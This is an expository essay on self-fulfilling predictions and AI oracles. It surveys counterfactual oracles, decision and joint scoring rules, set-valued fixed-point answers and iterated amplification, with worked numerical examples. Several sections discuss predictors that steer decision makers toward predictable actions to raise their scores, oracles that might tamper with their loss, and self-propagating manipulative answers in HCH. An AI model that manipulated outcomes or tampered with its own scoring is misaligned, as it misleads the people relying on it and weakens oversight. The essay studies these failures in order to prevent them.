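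Chan drops the scoring rule and pays a constant amount k, whatever the forecast and the outcome. The expected reward is k minus the expected fine, and this reward is highest at r = p if the chance of exposure is strictly convex in the report. Any positive k works, so this is a class of rules. The payment persuades the forecaster to take part, and the audit provides the entire incentive to be honest.

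The solution requires the chance of exposure to depend on the gap between r and p, so the auditor needs some knowledge of p. But p is the probability that the event would have had without the forecast, which nobody can observe directly once the forecast is public. Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the true one, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. A constant salary also gives the forecaster no reason to learn more about p than it needs to pass the audit.

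Chan's standard of honesty also differs from that of Oesterheld and colleagues. Chan rewards the forecaster for reporting the probability as it stood before the forecast had any influence. Under drift, this probability is also the fixed point, so the two standards agree, but under reversion they usually differ. If a candidate has an 80 percent chance of winning before the forecast, Chan's rule rewards a report of 80 percent, and publishing it lowers her chance to about 69 percent. A forecast of about 73 percent would have been accurate, but the forecaster would have risked a fine for it.

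## Changing the question or the score so that honesty pays

A flat payment with audits works only if the auditor has some idea what the forecaster should have said. Without such an auditor, a designer can change the question or the comparison that determines the forecaster's pay. The newspaper could ask how likely a run would be if nobody read the forecast. It could also ask for a separate forecast for each step the authorities might take, have two forecasters compete, or ask for a range determined by a fixed rule. Each option gives the newspaper somewhat different information, so the choice depends on what it wants to know as well as on cost.

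### Scoring only unread answers

A predictor can't gain by influencing an event if it earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, base their counterfactual oracle on this idea. For each question, the procedure is:

1. The oracle submits an answer, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random draw erases the answer with a small probability ε.
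3. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and pays the oracle by a strictly proper scoring rule.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle receives nothing and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle's expected reward is ε times its expected score on unread answers. An unread answer can't affect the outcome, so the true probability stays the same whatever the oracle reports, as McCarthy's assumption requires. The best report is therefore the probability of the event given that nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same thing with a diagram of two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the answer's effects in the first can't raise it.

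In the bank example, the oracle would honestly report 25 percent, which is the risk if no forecast is published. Once the newspaper prints that figure, it is five points too high. This may not matter to someone who asks about a danger in order to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that such a person wants the prediction to be self-defeating.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Company i earns 26 − i if nobody reads its forecast. If investors read it, the company earns 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts, but not on forecasts that investors read. Company 20 earns 6 if its forecast goes unread, but 7.8 if investors read a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would be correct if investors read it, because 0.7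 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

### The price of the erasures

With an erasure rate of ε, N questions yield εN unread, scored answers on average. Estimating a 25 percent risk with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 470 of these answers, and the last column of the table shows how many questions the newspaper must ask to get them.

| Erasure rate | Unread answers per 1,000 questions | Chance of none in 100 questions | Questions for 470 unread answers |
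|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 90% | 470,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 37% | 47,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.003% | 4,700 |

The newspaper discards about 470 answers at any of these rates, and a higher rate only lets it collect them sooner. One erasure can cover several questions, so discarding a briefing with 50 forecasts yields 50 scores, although the scores may depend on the same events. A model that learns from similar banks also needs fewer unread answers about each kind of bank.

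The draw has to be unpredictable, because a model that could tell in advance which answers would go unread could be accurate on those and say anything on the rest. In the Arbital article *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano therefore has the designer choose the training cases at random after the model has answered, so the model can't distinguish training from ordinary use. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that the scheme amounts to supervised learning on the randomly chosen cases, as long as the model's output can't affect the labels. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, says the scheme doesn't need a reward function, since it also works for a model that only continues a sequence.

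The outcome must also become known when nobody reads the answer. Suppose a hospital asks an oracle whether a new treatment will work and tries it only if the oracle predicts that it will. After an erasure the hospital has no answer to act on, so it may never try the treatment, and then there is no outcome to score the answer against. To get useful answers, the hospital has to test the treatment after an erasure too.

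### When other predictors are still read

Erasing one forecast does not remove the influence of others. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after the first oracle's answer has been erased. The first oracle could predict this, and its best answer would then account for how the second oracle's answer affects its readers.

The same problem arises without any such mistake if several organizations train their own oracles. Suppose two newspapers cover the same banks, and each erases 1 percent of its forecasts by its own draw. When the first newspaper erases a forecast, the second still prints one 99 percent of the time. If readers react to the second newspaper's forecast q as the response function f describes, the first oracle learns to report

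0.99 × f(q) + 0.01 × 0.25.

The second oracle learns from the first in the same way. If both start at 70 percent, they push each other up to about 88 percent, and if both start at 50 percent, they end near 10 percent. Each one trains only on forecasts that nobody read, but together they behave almost like a single newspaper that retrains on its published forecasts.

A shared draw that erases both forecasts would bring both oracles back to 25 percent. But every predictor with a noticeable influence on the banks would have to join the draw, including competitors' predictors. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* likewise says that the safety of counterfactual oracles depends on how several oracles interact, on the exact counterfactual, and on how the model represents it internally.

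### Doubts about what the oracle learns

Commenting on the forum post on supervised learning, the researcher Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the loss, and that a capable model might tamper with it. The post's author replied that the danger seems much smaller if the machine only compares a stored answer with an independent label, but conceded that a model whose goal is accurate answers and a model whose goal is a low computed loss behave identically until one of them has a chance to tamper, so training on unread answers can't distinguish them.

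The designer can also move the erasures into a model of the world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design in which answers go unread only in the simulated world that the system uses for planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a simpler version, asking the predictor for a probability on the assumption that its output has no influence. Neither method requires the newspaper to discard real answers, but both rely on the predictor's model of a situation that may never have occurred. If the assumption contradicts the training data, any probability may seem valid. This second proposal therefore adds another copy of the predictor, which assesses whether showing people the first copy's answer could do harm but does not change the answer.

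In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. Someone who reads the answer is no longer in the situation it describes, so if the outcome depends on what that person believes, this is the wrong question to ask.

### Restricting the possible answers

Another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a short list of harmless ones. An answer on the list can still be self-fulfilling, so they recommend the design for questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle responds.

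The bank run fails this test. Suppose the oracle may only say "yes" or "no", it earns a point for being right, and readers treat the two answers as forecasts of 100 and 0 percent. Without an answer, the risk of a run is 25 percent, so "no" is the better prediction. But once readers react to the answer, "yes" is right 94.6 percent of the time and "no" 91.9 percent. An oracle that maximizes its points therefore says "yes" and probably ruins the bank.

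### Forecasts for each possible action

A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each value of some variable A, such as each action a government might take. In the social-distancing example, no single forecast of a Covid-19 wave could be correct, because the forecast determined whether the government acted. But the conditional forecast "certain without distancing, impossible with it" is correct whatever the government does.

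Boeken and colleagues define when this works. An outcome is forecast-invariant given A if the forecast makes no difference to the outcome's probability once we know A. They also split the correctness of a conditional forecast into two parts. The forecast is observationally correct if it is right about every action that can still occur after it is made, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions it has ruled out.

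Their main theorem on when correct forecasts exist uses causal graphs, whose arrows show what can influence what but not how strongly. Every world that fits a given graph has a correct conditional forecast if and only if A blocks all paths from the forecast to the outcome. If A blocks them, the true probabilities given A don't depend on the forecast, so the forecaster can report them. If some path avoids A, then in some worlds that fit the graph, readers always make the forecast wrong. For example, a bank run might be certain unless the forecast gives it probability 1 under some action, in which case it never happens. Particular worlds with such a path can still have correct forecasts, as in the case of the bank with three fixed points.

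Suppose the forecaster tells a bank supervisor that the risk of a run is 5 percent if the supervisor lends the bank cash and 30 percent otherwise. If only the supervisor sees the forecast, it may affect the chance of a run only through the loan decision. If the newspaper prints it, it can also affect that chance through depositors' reactions. The forecaster could add the depositors' withdrawals to A, but those withdrawals are most of what the newspaper wanted to predict.

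A similar problem arises when the list of actions is coarse. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a diner who asks a forecaster how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant, without saying what they would order. If the forecaster predicts little enjoyment, the diner might choose a cheap dish that then disappoints.

### The action that nobody took

Conditional forecasts also create a new incentive to lie, because the decision maker takes only one action and can score only the forecast for that action. Othman and Sandholm identified the problem in 2010, and Boeken and colleagues adapt one of their examples. In a version about the bank, plan X would save it with probability 0.5 and plan Y with probability 0.25, and the supervisor adopts whichever plan looks better.

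An honest forecaster leads the supervisor to choose X and earns an expected quadratic score of 0.5. If the forecaster instead falsely gives X a 20 percent chance and reports honestly on Y, the supervisor chooses Y. The expected score is then 0.625, because Y's outcome is easier to predict. The false forecast for X is never scored, because nobody tries X.

Hudson gives a hospital example with higher stakes. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70 percent. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90 percent without this care and 20 percent with it. A predictor that maximizes its score reports exactly 70 percent, so these patients don't get the care. If the hospital asks for conditional forecasts instead, the predictor reports a 90 percent risk without the care and an even higher risk with it. The hospital again withholds the care, and most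 of these patients die, as the predictor forecast.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can prevent this if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. Boeken and colleagues considered other ways of deciding and proved that, for every scoring rule of the usual kind, some decision procedure rewards a false forecast more than any correct one, even when the outcome is forecast-invariant. Their proof uses a procedure that favors the more predictable action only in response to one particular false forecast.

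### Decision scoring rules

A decision scoring rule scores conditional forecasts, taking the decision into account. One kind gives the forecaster a share of the benefit. If the supervisor values a saved bank at 1 and a failed one at 0, the forecaster receives 1 if the bank survives. This gives it an incentive to steer the supervisor to plan X, as Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020. But it can still misstate the probabilities, since "90 percent for X and 10 percent for Y" leads to the same plan and the same score as the true probabilities would.

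Boeken and colleagues remove this freedom by adding a small score for accuracy. If the expected values of every pair of actions differ by more than Δ, they add Δ times a strictly proper score that lies between 0 and 1. The two plans differ by 0.25, so Δ can be 0.2. With 1 minus the squared error as the accuracy score, an honest forecast scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, while steering the supervisor to Y scores at most 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125, or about 0.41. Among the forecasts that lead to X, only those that give X exactly 50 percent score the full 0.65.

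The designer must specify the value of every outcome, which Hudson considers often too difficult in open-ended situations. The payment can also fail if an outcome changes what the decision maker wants or is able to report. Finally, the payment gives the predictor a stake in the outcome, which a designer who wanted a neutral source of information may not accept.

Chen and co-authors proposed in 2011 that the decision maker choose at random, giving every action some chance, and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. The score for an action with a 1 percent chance is then multiplied by 100 when that action is taken, so on average every forecast carries the same weight whatever the decision maker prefers. For the two plans, an honest forecaster scores an average of 0.5 + 0.625 = 1.125 in total. Reporting 20 percent for X lowers the total to 0.945, because the lie reduces the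 score for X by 0.18 and no longer brings any gain.

Random choice alone isn't enough to make honesty score higher. If the supervisor takes the better-looking plan 90 percent of the time and doesn't divide the scores, the lie still earns 0.59, compared with 0.51 for honesty.

The decision maker must know the exact probabilities and must sometimes actually take bad actions. If the intensive care unit denied extra care to a random 1 percent of 10,000 such patients, about 70 more of them would die. A lower probability would cause fewer deaths, but the scores would be noisier and training would need more data.

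### Scoring the error without the difficulty

Lying about plan X improves the forecaster's expected score because the score rewards predictable events as well as accurate forecasts. The expected squared error of a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is the true probability. The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing only the first term, which they call the performative divergence.

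The client doesn't know q, so it has to estimate the divergence from several comparable cases with the same forecast. If the event occurs in a share s of n cases, the estimate is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for the random variation in s, so the estimate is right on average. If the newspaper announces 10 percent for 20 similar banks and three of them have runs, then s = 0.15 and the estimate is 0.0025 − 0.0067 = −0.0042. A single estimate can be negative, but the penalty for an accurate forecast averages zero over many groups of banks. The method works for any group of at least two cases, though small groups give very noisy scores.

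This method requires only that a correct forecast exists, not conditional forecasts or forecast-invariance. For the bank, the expected penalty is (f(p) − p)², which is zero at 10, 60 and 90 percent and about 0.003 at 100 percent. The forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating and is indifferent between the fixed points, which no strictly proper scoring rule can achieve. Something else then has to determine which of the three the newspaper prints. With conditional forecasts, the forecaster can still lie without penalty about actions that have no chance of occurring.

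Combining the divergence with conditional forecasts also simplifies retraining. If the outcome is forecast-invariant given A and every action always has some chance of occurring, one round of fitting gives a correct forecast, and further rounds don't change it. This forecast is also performatively optimal when the divergence is the loss. The bank's forecaster needed about a dozen rounds because each new forecast changed the target, which doesn't happen here. The result assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities, and Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

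### Setting predictors against each other

In Hudson's joint scoring rules, two or more predictors give conditional forecasts and the decision maker acts. Each predictor then receives its own score for the chosen action minus the average score of the others, so the payments always sum to zero. The rules don't require random decisions or a price for every outcome.

If the chosen action has an easily predictable outcome, every honest predictor's score rises by the same amount, so the differences between their scores stay at zero. A predictor therefore gains nothing by making the world more predictable. In terms of the earlier formula, with two predictors, the first one's stake in the event is g(p₁) − g(p₂), which is zero when both report the same probability. For any given action, a predictor's report doesn't affect the others' scores, so the predictor still does best by reporting the truth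 about that action.

The decision maker also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts. In the version that Hudson calls ISA-max, the decision maker judges each action only by its most favorable forecast and takes the action that ranks highest. The table shows the expected payments for the two rescue plans when the other predictor is honest.

| First predictor's report | Alone, with a quadratic score | Against an honest rival |
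|---|---|---|
| X 50%, Y 25% (honest) | X chosen, 0.50 | X chosen, 0 |
| X 20%, Y 25% | Y chosen, 0.625 | X chosen, −0.18 |
| X 50%, Y 60% | Y chosen, 0.38 | Y chosen, −0.245 |

The predictors can't settle on the same false forecast either. If both gave X a 20 percent chance, the supervisor would choose Y and both would score zero. But either one could report the true 50 percent, get X chosen and gain 0.18 while the other lost the same amount. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and all forecasts for that action are honest.

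Forecasts for the actions that are not chosen need not be honest. A predictor could say that plan Y has no chance of success. To exploit this lie, the rival would have to get Y chosen by claiming that its chance is more than 50 percent, which would be a larger error than the lie. Rivals can exploit larger lies, so competition limits them. A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for several actions can choose randomly among those they find acceptable. They can give catastrophic actions zero probability, which Chen and co-authors' scheme does not allow.

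The decision maker can handle a long list of actions by splitting it in half, asking the predictors to compare the halves and repeating with the better half, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum payments of this form have the desired property. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this incentive, so a developer who wants it has to build it in.

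The proofs assume that all predictors know the true probabilities. If one predictor knew more about plan Y than its rival did, it would expect to win if Y were chosen, and so would have a reason to get Y chosen. Hudson names differences in information as a question for further work.

### What the joint-scoring experiments found

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an invented environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker with random preferences usually took the action that looked best. During training, the full gradient included the effect of the forecasts on the decision, so it rewarded manipulation.

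Hudson implemented the competition in two ways. One scored the model against a frozen copy of itself that made identical predictions. The other used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different predictions from the same model.

Without competition, the model became most accurate about the actions the decision maker took, because it steered the decision maker toward predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's benefit stopped growing. With either form of competition, both accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's benefit continued to rise.

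Another experiment started from models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two different predictions removed this behavior faster and more completely than blocking the gradient through the decision. Competition against an identical copy had about the same effect as blocking the gradient. This is expected, because the difference between identical scores is zero whatever the decision maker does, so the influence term vanishes and leaves a stop-gradient update. The advantage of the dropout version over the identical copy was not statistically significant.

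The results also held with a different scoring rule, with more than two predictors and after training on historical data. They show that the payment removes an incentive that the experimenter put into the gradient, but not how a large model would behave if it had learned to search for influential answers in some other way.

### Reporting a set chosen in advance

A forecaster with no reason to misreport still has to choose between fixed points. Heitzig wants to remove this choice while still letting predictions influence outcomes, since people consult an oracle to act on what they learn. The oracle reports a set of probabilities determined by a rule chosen in advance.

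Requiring only that the true probability fall within the announced set doesn't single out an answer. For the bank, the set containing only 10 percent would qualify, and so would the set containing only 90 percent. These sets don't overlap, so there is no smallest qualifying set contained in both. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 would also qualify, but it gives no information.

Heitzig therefore considers what readers may do with the answer. Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle announces the set C, and let f(∅) be the baseline, the probability if it declines to answer. Someone who hears C may settle on any smaller set C′ within it and act on that. The map F collects all the results:

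F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }.

The oracle should announce a set C with F(C) = C. The true probability then lies in C whatever part of the answer readers adopt, and every value in C could result from readers adopting some part of it.

F is monotone, meaning that enlarging C can only add elements to F(C). By a theorem of Knaster and Tarski, such a map has a least fixed point, one that lies inside all the others. This fixed point is the intersection M of all sets C for which F(C) lies inside C. M lies inside each such C, so F(M) lies inside F(C) and therefore inside C. Since this holds for every such C, F(M) lies inside M. Applying F again shows that F(F(M)) lies inside F(M), so F(M) is also one of these sets. M therefore lies inside F(M), and the two are equal. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this argument doesn't require f to be continuous, and it picks out a particular answer.

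### The interval answer for a yes-or-no event

For a single event, Heitzig recommends restricting the oracle's answers to intervals. Let g(p) be the event's true probability after the oracle announces the single value p. The theorem assumes that g is continuous and never falls as p rises, and that announcing an interval never produces a probability outside the range that its individual values would produce. The answer is then the interval from the baseline to the fixed point reached by starting at the baseline and repeatedly correcting the prediction.

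For the bank, g is the response function f from before. It rises everywhere except very close to zero, which doesn't matter here. Starting from the baseline of 25 percent, repeated correction gives 19.9, 15.7, 12.9 and 11.3 percent and approaches 10 percent. The oracle therefore reports "between 10 and 25 percent". Readers who believe this range, or settle on any part of it, bring about a risk between 10 and 20 percent. Readers who ignore it leave the risk at 25 percent, so the answer is correct in all these cases.

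If nobody's reaction matters, the interval shrinks to the single true probability. If the baseline had been 65 percent, the answer would have been 65 to 90 percent. The answer is very sensitive to the baseline near the unstable fixed point of 60 percent. A baseline of 59 percent gives 10 to 59 percent, while one of 61 percent gives 61 to 90 percent, so an oracle that slightly misestimates the baseline could report the wrong interval.

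Heitzig also describes a wider answer, the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every single-valued fixed point. In the bank example, this set runs from 10 to 90 percent. It treats all fixed points alike, but depositors would learn little from it.

The assumption about ranges can fail. In Heitzig's own example, a start-up's chance of success has fixed points at 10, 80 and 90 percent and a baseline of 40 percent. An ambiguous answer unsettles the founder and pulls the chance back toward 40 percent. Without the restriction to intervals, the least fixed point consists of every value from 10 to about 26 percent, plus scattered values up to 40 percent. The wider answer runs from 10 to 90 percent.

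To compute an answer in practice, the oracle can round the ends of the interval outward, for example to whole percentages. This leaves only finitely many possible answers, and the calculation always stops. It is harder to estimate how people would react to every set the oracle might announce, because only the announced set produces an outcome to learn from. Heitzig leaves this problem open.

### Use in the Scientist AI programme

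The Scientist AI programme aims to build a system that understands the world without wanting to change it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as resting on the ability to act, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. They want to limit the first two while increasing the third. The design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* includes a Predictor, which makes the estimates, and a Scaffold, which chooses the announcement.

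Heitzig's construction fits this division. A trained network would be the Predictor and estimate the event's probability after each hypothetical answer. A search procedure in the Scaffold would then compute the least fixed point from these estimates. The developer can train the network with ordinary cross-entropy, because the network predicts single probabilities even though the system reports a set. Gradients must not flow back through the search, or the network's training reward would again depend on which answer the search selects.

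One criterion the programme suggests for the Scaffold's choice is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm. Heitzig offers the least fixed point as a criterion that requires no judgement about which future is better. For that reason, it gives the newspaper no grounds to prefer the forecast that saves the bank. It also yields a set, whereas the Scaffold is supposed to release one output.

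A set may be easier to use in the system's safety checks. If the Scaffold blocks any action with more than a 20 percent risk of harm, it would allow an action with a single estimate of 15 percent. Given a range of 10 to 25 percent, the Scaffold would hold back or refer the case to a person.

### Which remedies have been tried

Armstrong and O'Rourke and, separately, Hudson trained small neural networks with their remedies in invented environments. Boeken and colleagues tested their divergence estimates on synthetic data, but their accuracy bonus for decision scoring rests on a proof. The impossibility result of Othman and Sandholm and the schemes of Chen and co-authors and of Oesterheld and Conitzer also rest on proofs. Heitzig offers proofs and examples computed from made-up reaction functions, but did not train a predictor. A developer who adopts one of these remedies for a large language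 model would have to test whether it works at that scale.

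## Iterated distillation as a prediction loop

The newspaper's forecaster can learn from bank runs, which happen outside its training process. In iterated distillation, a model learns from the answers of an overseer who has just consulted an earlier version of it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that the standard for a good answer is implicit in how the overseer combines the model's answers to subquestions, with no external measure to define it. If the loop settles on a wrong answer, no outside event will reveal the error.

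### The map from answers to answers

We can picture a model's answering policy as a table that gives the probability of each possible answer to every question. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Applying this procedure to every question produces another such table, so Amp maps one answering policy to another, just as the response function f maps one probability to another.

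Hubinger's "imitative amplification" repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). If the imitation is perfect, each round replaces M with Amp(M). The procedure is repeated retraining on the overseer's answers, and a policy with M = Amp(M) is performatively stable.

The same equation, M = Amp(M), defines HCH. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) uses the name Hugh for the person who consults the perfect imitation. The definition requires only that M satisfy this equation, so if the equation has several solutions, each one fits the definition.

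In the training setup of Christiano and colleagues, the overseer asks the main model a fixed number of subquestions, one after another, and then writes an answer. To save human labor, a helper model learns to imitate the overseer and produces the answers that the main model learns from. All of this runs in parallel, so those answers change while the main model is learning them. At first the main model answers at random, so its replies to subquestions are useless to the overseer. But the overseer can answer some questions alone, and the main model learns those. The overseer can then use the model's answers to those questions to answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns next.

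### Why well-founded questions have a single answer

Questions are well-founded if every chain of subquestions ends without returning to the original question. If the questions are well-founded, M = Amp(M) has exactly one solution, and training with perfect imitation reaches it from any starting model.

The overseer answers questions that need no subquestions without the model, so after one perfect round the new model answers them as HCH would. In the second round, the overseer gets correct replies to these questions and can therefore give the HCH answer to any question that has only these as subquestions. The model then learns those answers too. Each further round adds the questions whose longest chain of subquestions is one step longer. The whole table is correct after as many rounds as there are questions in the longest chain, counting the original question. The solution is also unique,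 because any two solutions would have to agree on the questions without subquestions, then on those one step above, and so on.

A toy task from Christiano and colleagues shows how short the chains can be. The model is given a rule that rearranges the numbers from 1 to 64 and must predict where a number ends up after k applications of the rule, for k up to 64. Suppose the overseer can look up the result of a single application and otherwise splits k into two halves. The chain of questions for k = 64 then runs through 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so seven perfect rounds are enough for every k.

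Christiano and colleagues relate their method to the Bellman update, which re-estimates the value of a position in a game from the current estimates for the positions that can follow. If the game always ends, the estimates become correct first for the final positions and then for progressively earlier ones. In their method, the overseer's unaided answers to the simplest questions take the place of the final result, which in a game is determined by the rules.

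Real rounds are imperfect. Hubinger notes that imitative amplification leads to HCH only in the limit of a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take infinite data, model size and training time. Christiano and colleagues add that, in practice, the training questions must include the subquestions overseers ask as well as the questions people care about. If a subquestion is left out, training never corrects the model's answer to it.

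Small errors can also multiply along the chains. Suppose every imitation is right 99 percent of the time, each overseer asks ten subquestions, and one wrong reply makes the overseer's answer wrong. The model is then right on 99 percent of the simplest questions, about 90 percent of those one step above, 33 percent of those two steps above, and almost none of those three steps above. The overseer has to cross-check the replies to avoid this, even though the equation has only one solution.

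### Circular questions and the universal answer

Suppose the overseer is asked whether clause 4 of a contract is enforceable, thinks this depends on clause 9, and adopts the model's verdict on clause 9. When asked about clause 9, the overseer adopts the model's verdict on clause 4. There are then two fixed points, "yes" to both clauses and "no" to both. If the first model's verdicts are "yes" on clause 4 and "no" on clause 9, perfect retraining swaps them in every round, so they never reach a fixed point.

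If the overseer instead reversed the model's verdict in one of the two cases, no table of definite answers would be a fixed point, and retraining would cycle through all four combinations. Assigning 50 percent to each clause would still be a probabilistic fixed point. By Brouwer's theorem, a probabilistic fixed point exists whenever there are finitely many questions and possible answers and the overseer's probabilities change continuously with the model's.

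If questions and answers have a maximum length, a loop with definite answers has only finitely many possible tables. If the overseer also always reacts to the same table in the same way, each table determines the next, so the loop must eventually return to an earlier table and repeat the same cycle from there. A fixed point is a cycle of length one. Reaching the cycle can take a very long time, since even 100 yes-or-no questions allow about 10³⁰ tables.

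In a comment on Christiano's post, the user cousin_it pointed out that the process defining HCH probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes the person who reads it into returning the same answer. Or its answers might reflect an irrational conviction, such as that God exists but nobody can communicate the proof. The commenter asked whether an approximation of HCH would lead to the right fixed point.

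Christiano agreed that if the questions aren't well-founded, specifying the human doesn't uniquely define HCH, so there is a class of solutions. If one of them is bad, he wrote, somebody has to rule it out, and he would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

A universal answer can sustain itself only if every overseer who returns it has read it first. This can't happen when the questions are well-founded, because every chain of questions ends with an overseer who doesn't consult the model. If those final overseers don't write the universal answer on their own, nobody above them ever sees it.

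### Attractors

A harmful text can still spread among well-founded questions if an overseer at the bottom happens to write it. Discussions of HCH on the AI Alignment Forum describe this in terms of an attractor, a set of texts where a person who reads one tends to write another. An attractor can spread through questions, which travel down the tree of consultations, or through answers, which travel up. For example, a very sad question might lead people to ask very sad subquestions until someone at the bottom answers without asking anything. Some attractors would be useful, such as careful answers that lead their readers to answer carefully.

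Answers also depend on the question, so few texts will reproduce themselves every time. A probable attractor is a set of texts that reproduces itself with high probability but not certainty, so it lasts for a limited number of levels. If each level preserves the pattern with probability 0.9, about a third of cases still show it after ten levels.

When a text departs slightly from a durable attractor's pattern, the reader's reply departs less, so the pattern repairs itself. This requires the slope of the response to be below 1. An exact pattern of flashing lights that hypnotized people into copying it would not last, because the first copying error would end the hypnosis. A lasting attractor is more likely to resemble an exaggerated form of ordinary human habits. These ideas are speculation about how people would behave, and no experiments support them.

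A unique fixed point can be a bad one. For example, suppose overseers at the bottom of the tree write a certain slogan once in 1,000 answers. Every overseer above them reads three subanswers and, if any contains the slogan, repeats it 99 percent of the time.

| Level of the tree | Share of answers with the slogan |
|---|---|
| 1 (no subquestions) | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 7.5% |
| 7 | 49% |
| 9 | 99% |

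All questions here are well-founded and HCH is uniquely defined, but nine levels up almost every answer is the slogan. This is memetic selection, in which texts multiply because people pass them on. Hubinger hopes that developers can prevent it by controlling what the people in the tree do. In this example, an overseer who passed on the slogan less than a third of the time would stop the growth.

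Some defenders of imitation argue that if faithful copies of human researchers would get stuck in a strange pattern of thought, the researchers themselves probably would too. The reply is that HCH consists of copies of one person who exchange short messages, while a researcher can talk to people who think differently and keeps a whole memory from one day to the next. A developer could put a varied group in the overseer's place, but this would help more with the lack of different perspectives than with the lack of memory.

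### An overseer who gives weight to the model

The next two examples use invented numbers. In both, the overseer consults the model about the question the model is learning to answer.

In the first, the overseer would say yes 70 percent of the time without help, perhaps because different people take the role or because the same person wavers. With probability w the overseer adopts the model's answer, and otherwise decides alone. If the model says yes with probability p, the overseer says yes with probability

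f(p) = 0.7 + w(p − 0.7).

This is the linear response from the discussion of scoring rules. Its only fixed point is 0.7 for any w below 1. Each perfect round multiplies the distance from that point by w, so the starting model eventually makes no difference.

Now suppose that imitation is slightly biased, so that each new model says yes with probability b higher than the overseer's. In the next round, the overseer reads the exaggerated answers and passes on a share w of the excess, and the next model adds b again. The shifts sum to b + wb + w²b + …, which is b/(1 − w). The table uses b = 0.01.

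| Weight w | Perfect rounds that cut the distance to a tenth | End point with an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 |

With w = 0.95, an error of one percentage point moves the result by 20 points. An auditor who compares the final model with the overseer it imitates will find 90 percent for the model and 89 for the overseer, the same small difference as in every earlier round. The auditor will see the larger difference only by comparing the model with an overseer who has no access to it. The drift is also slow enough that a model starting at 70 percent reaches only 78 percent after ten rounds, so a developer who stops there sees less than half of the eventual shift.

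Random errors shift the model's probability less than a constant error does, because they partly cancel. If w is 0.95 and the error in each round has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point, the model's probability fluctuates around 70 percent with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points.

The example also explains Christiano's distinction between two things one could build with a prediction algorithm P. One is P's prediction of HCH. The other, which he calls HCHᴾ, is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. He warns that they are totally different and that HCHᴾ will generally make worse predictions, though it is easier to implement. In the example, HCH says yes 70 percent of the time. Predicting HCH directly with an error of one percentage point gives 71 percent, while HCHᴾ with the same error gives 90 percent.

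### An overseer who follows a majority

In the second illustration, the evidence is evenly balanced and the overseer, without help, would say yes half the time. The overseer now draws three answers from the model. With probability w the overseer adopts the majority answer, and otherwise decides alone. The chance that at least two of the three answers are yes is 3p² − 2p³, so

f(p) = (1 − w)/2 + w(3p² − 2p³).

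A model that says yes half the time is always a fixed point. To find the others, let x be the distance of p from one half. The equation f(p) = p then becomes x = w(1.5x − 2x³), and apart from x = 0 its solutions satisfy

x² = 3/4 − 1/(2w).

The right-hand side is positive only if w is greater than 2/3. Beyond that weight the single fixed point splits into three.

| Weight w | Slope at 50% | Stable answers |
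|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | 31% and 69% |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 15% and 85% |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 6% and 94% |

With w = 0.9, a model that initially answers yes 51 percent of the time does so 69 percent of the time after ten perfect rounds and 93 percent after fifteen. A model that starts at 49 percent moves equally far toward no. The evidence supports neither side at any point. The overseer takes agreement among the three answers as a sign that they are right, although they come from the same model and share its bias.

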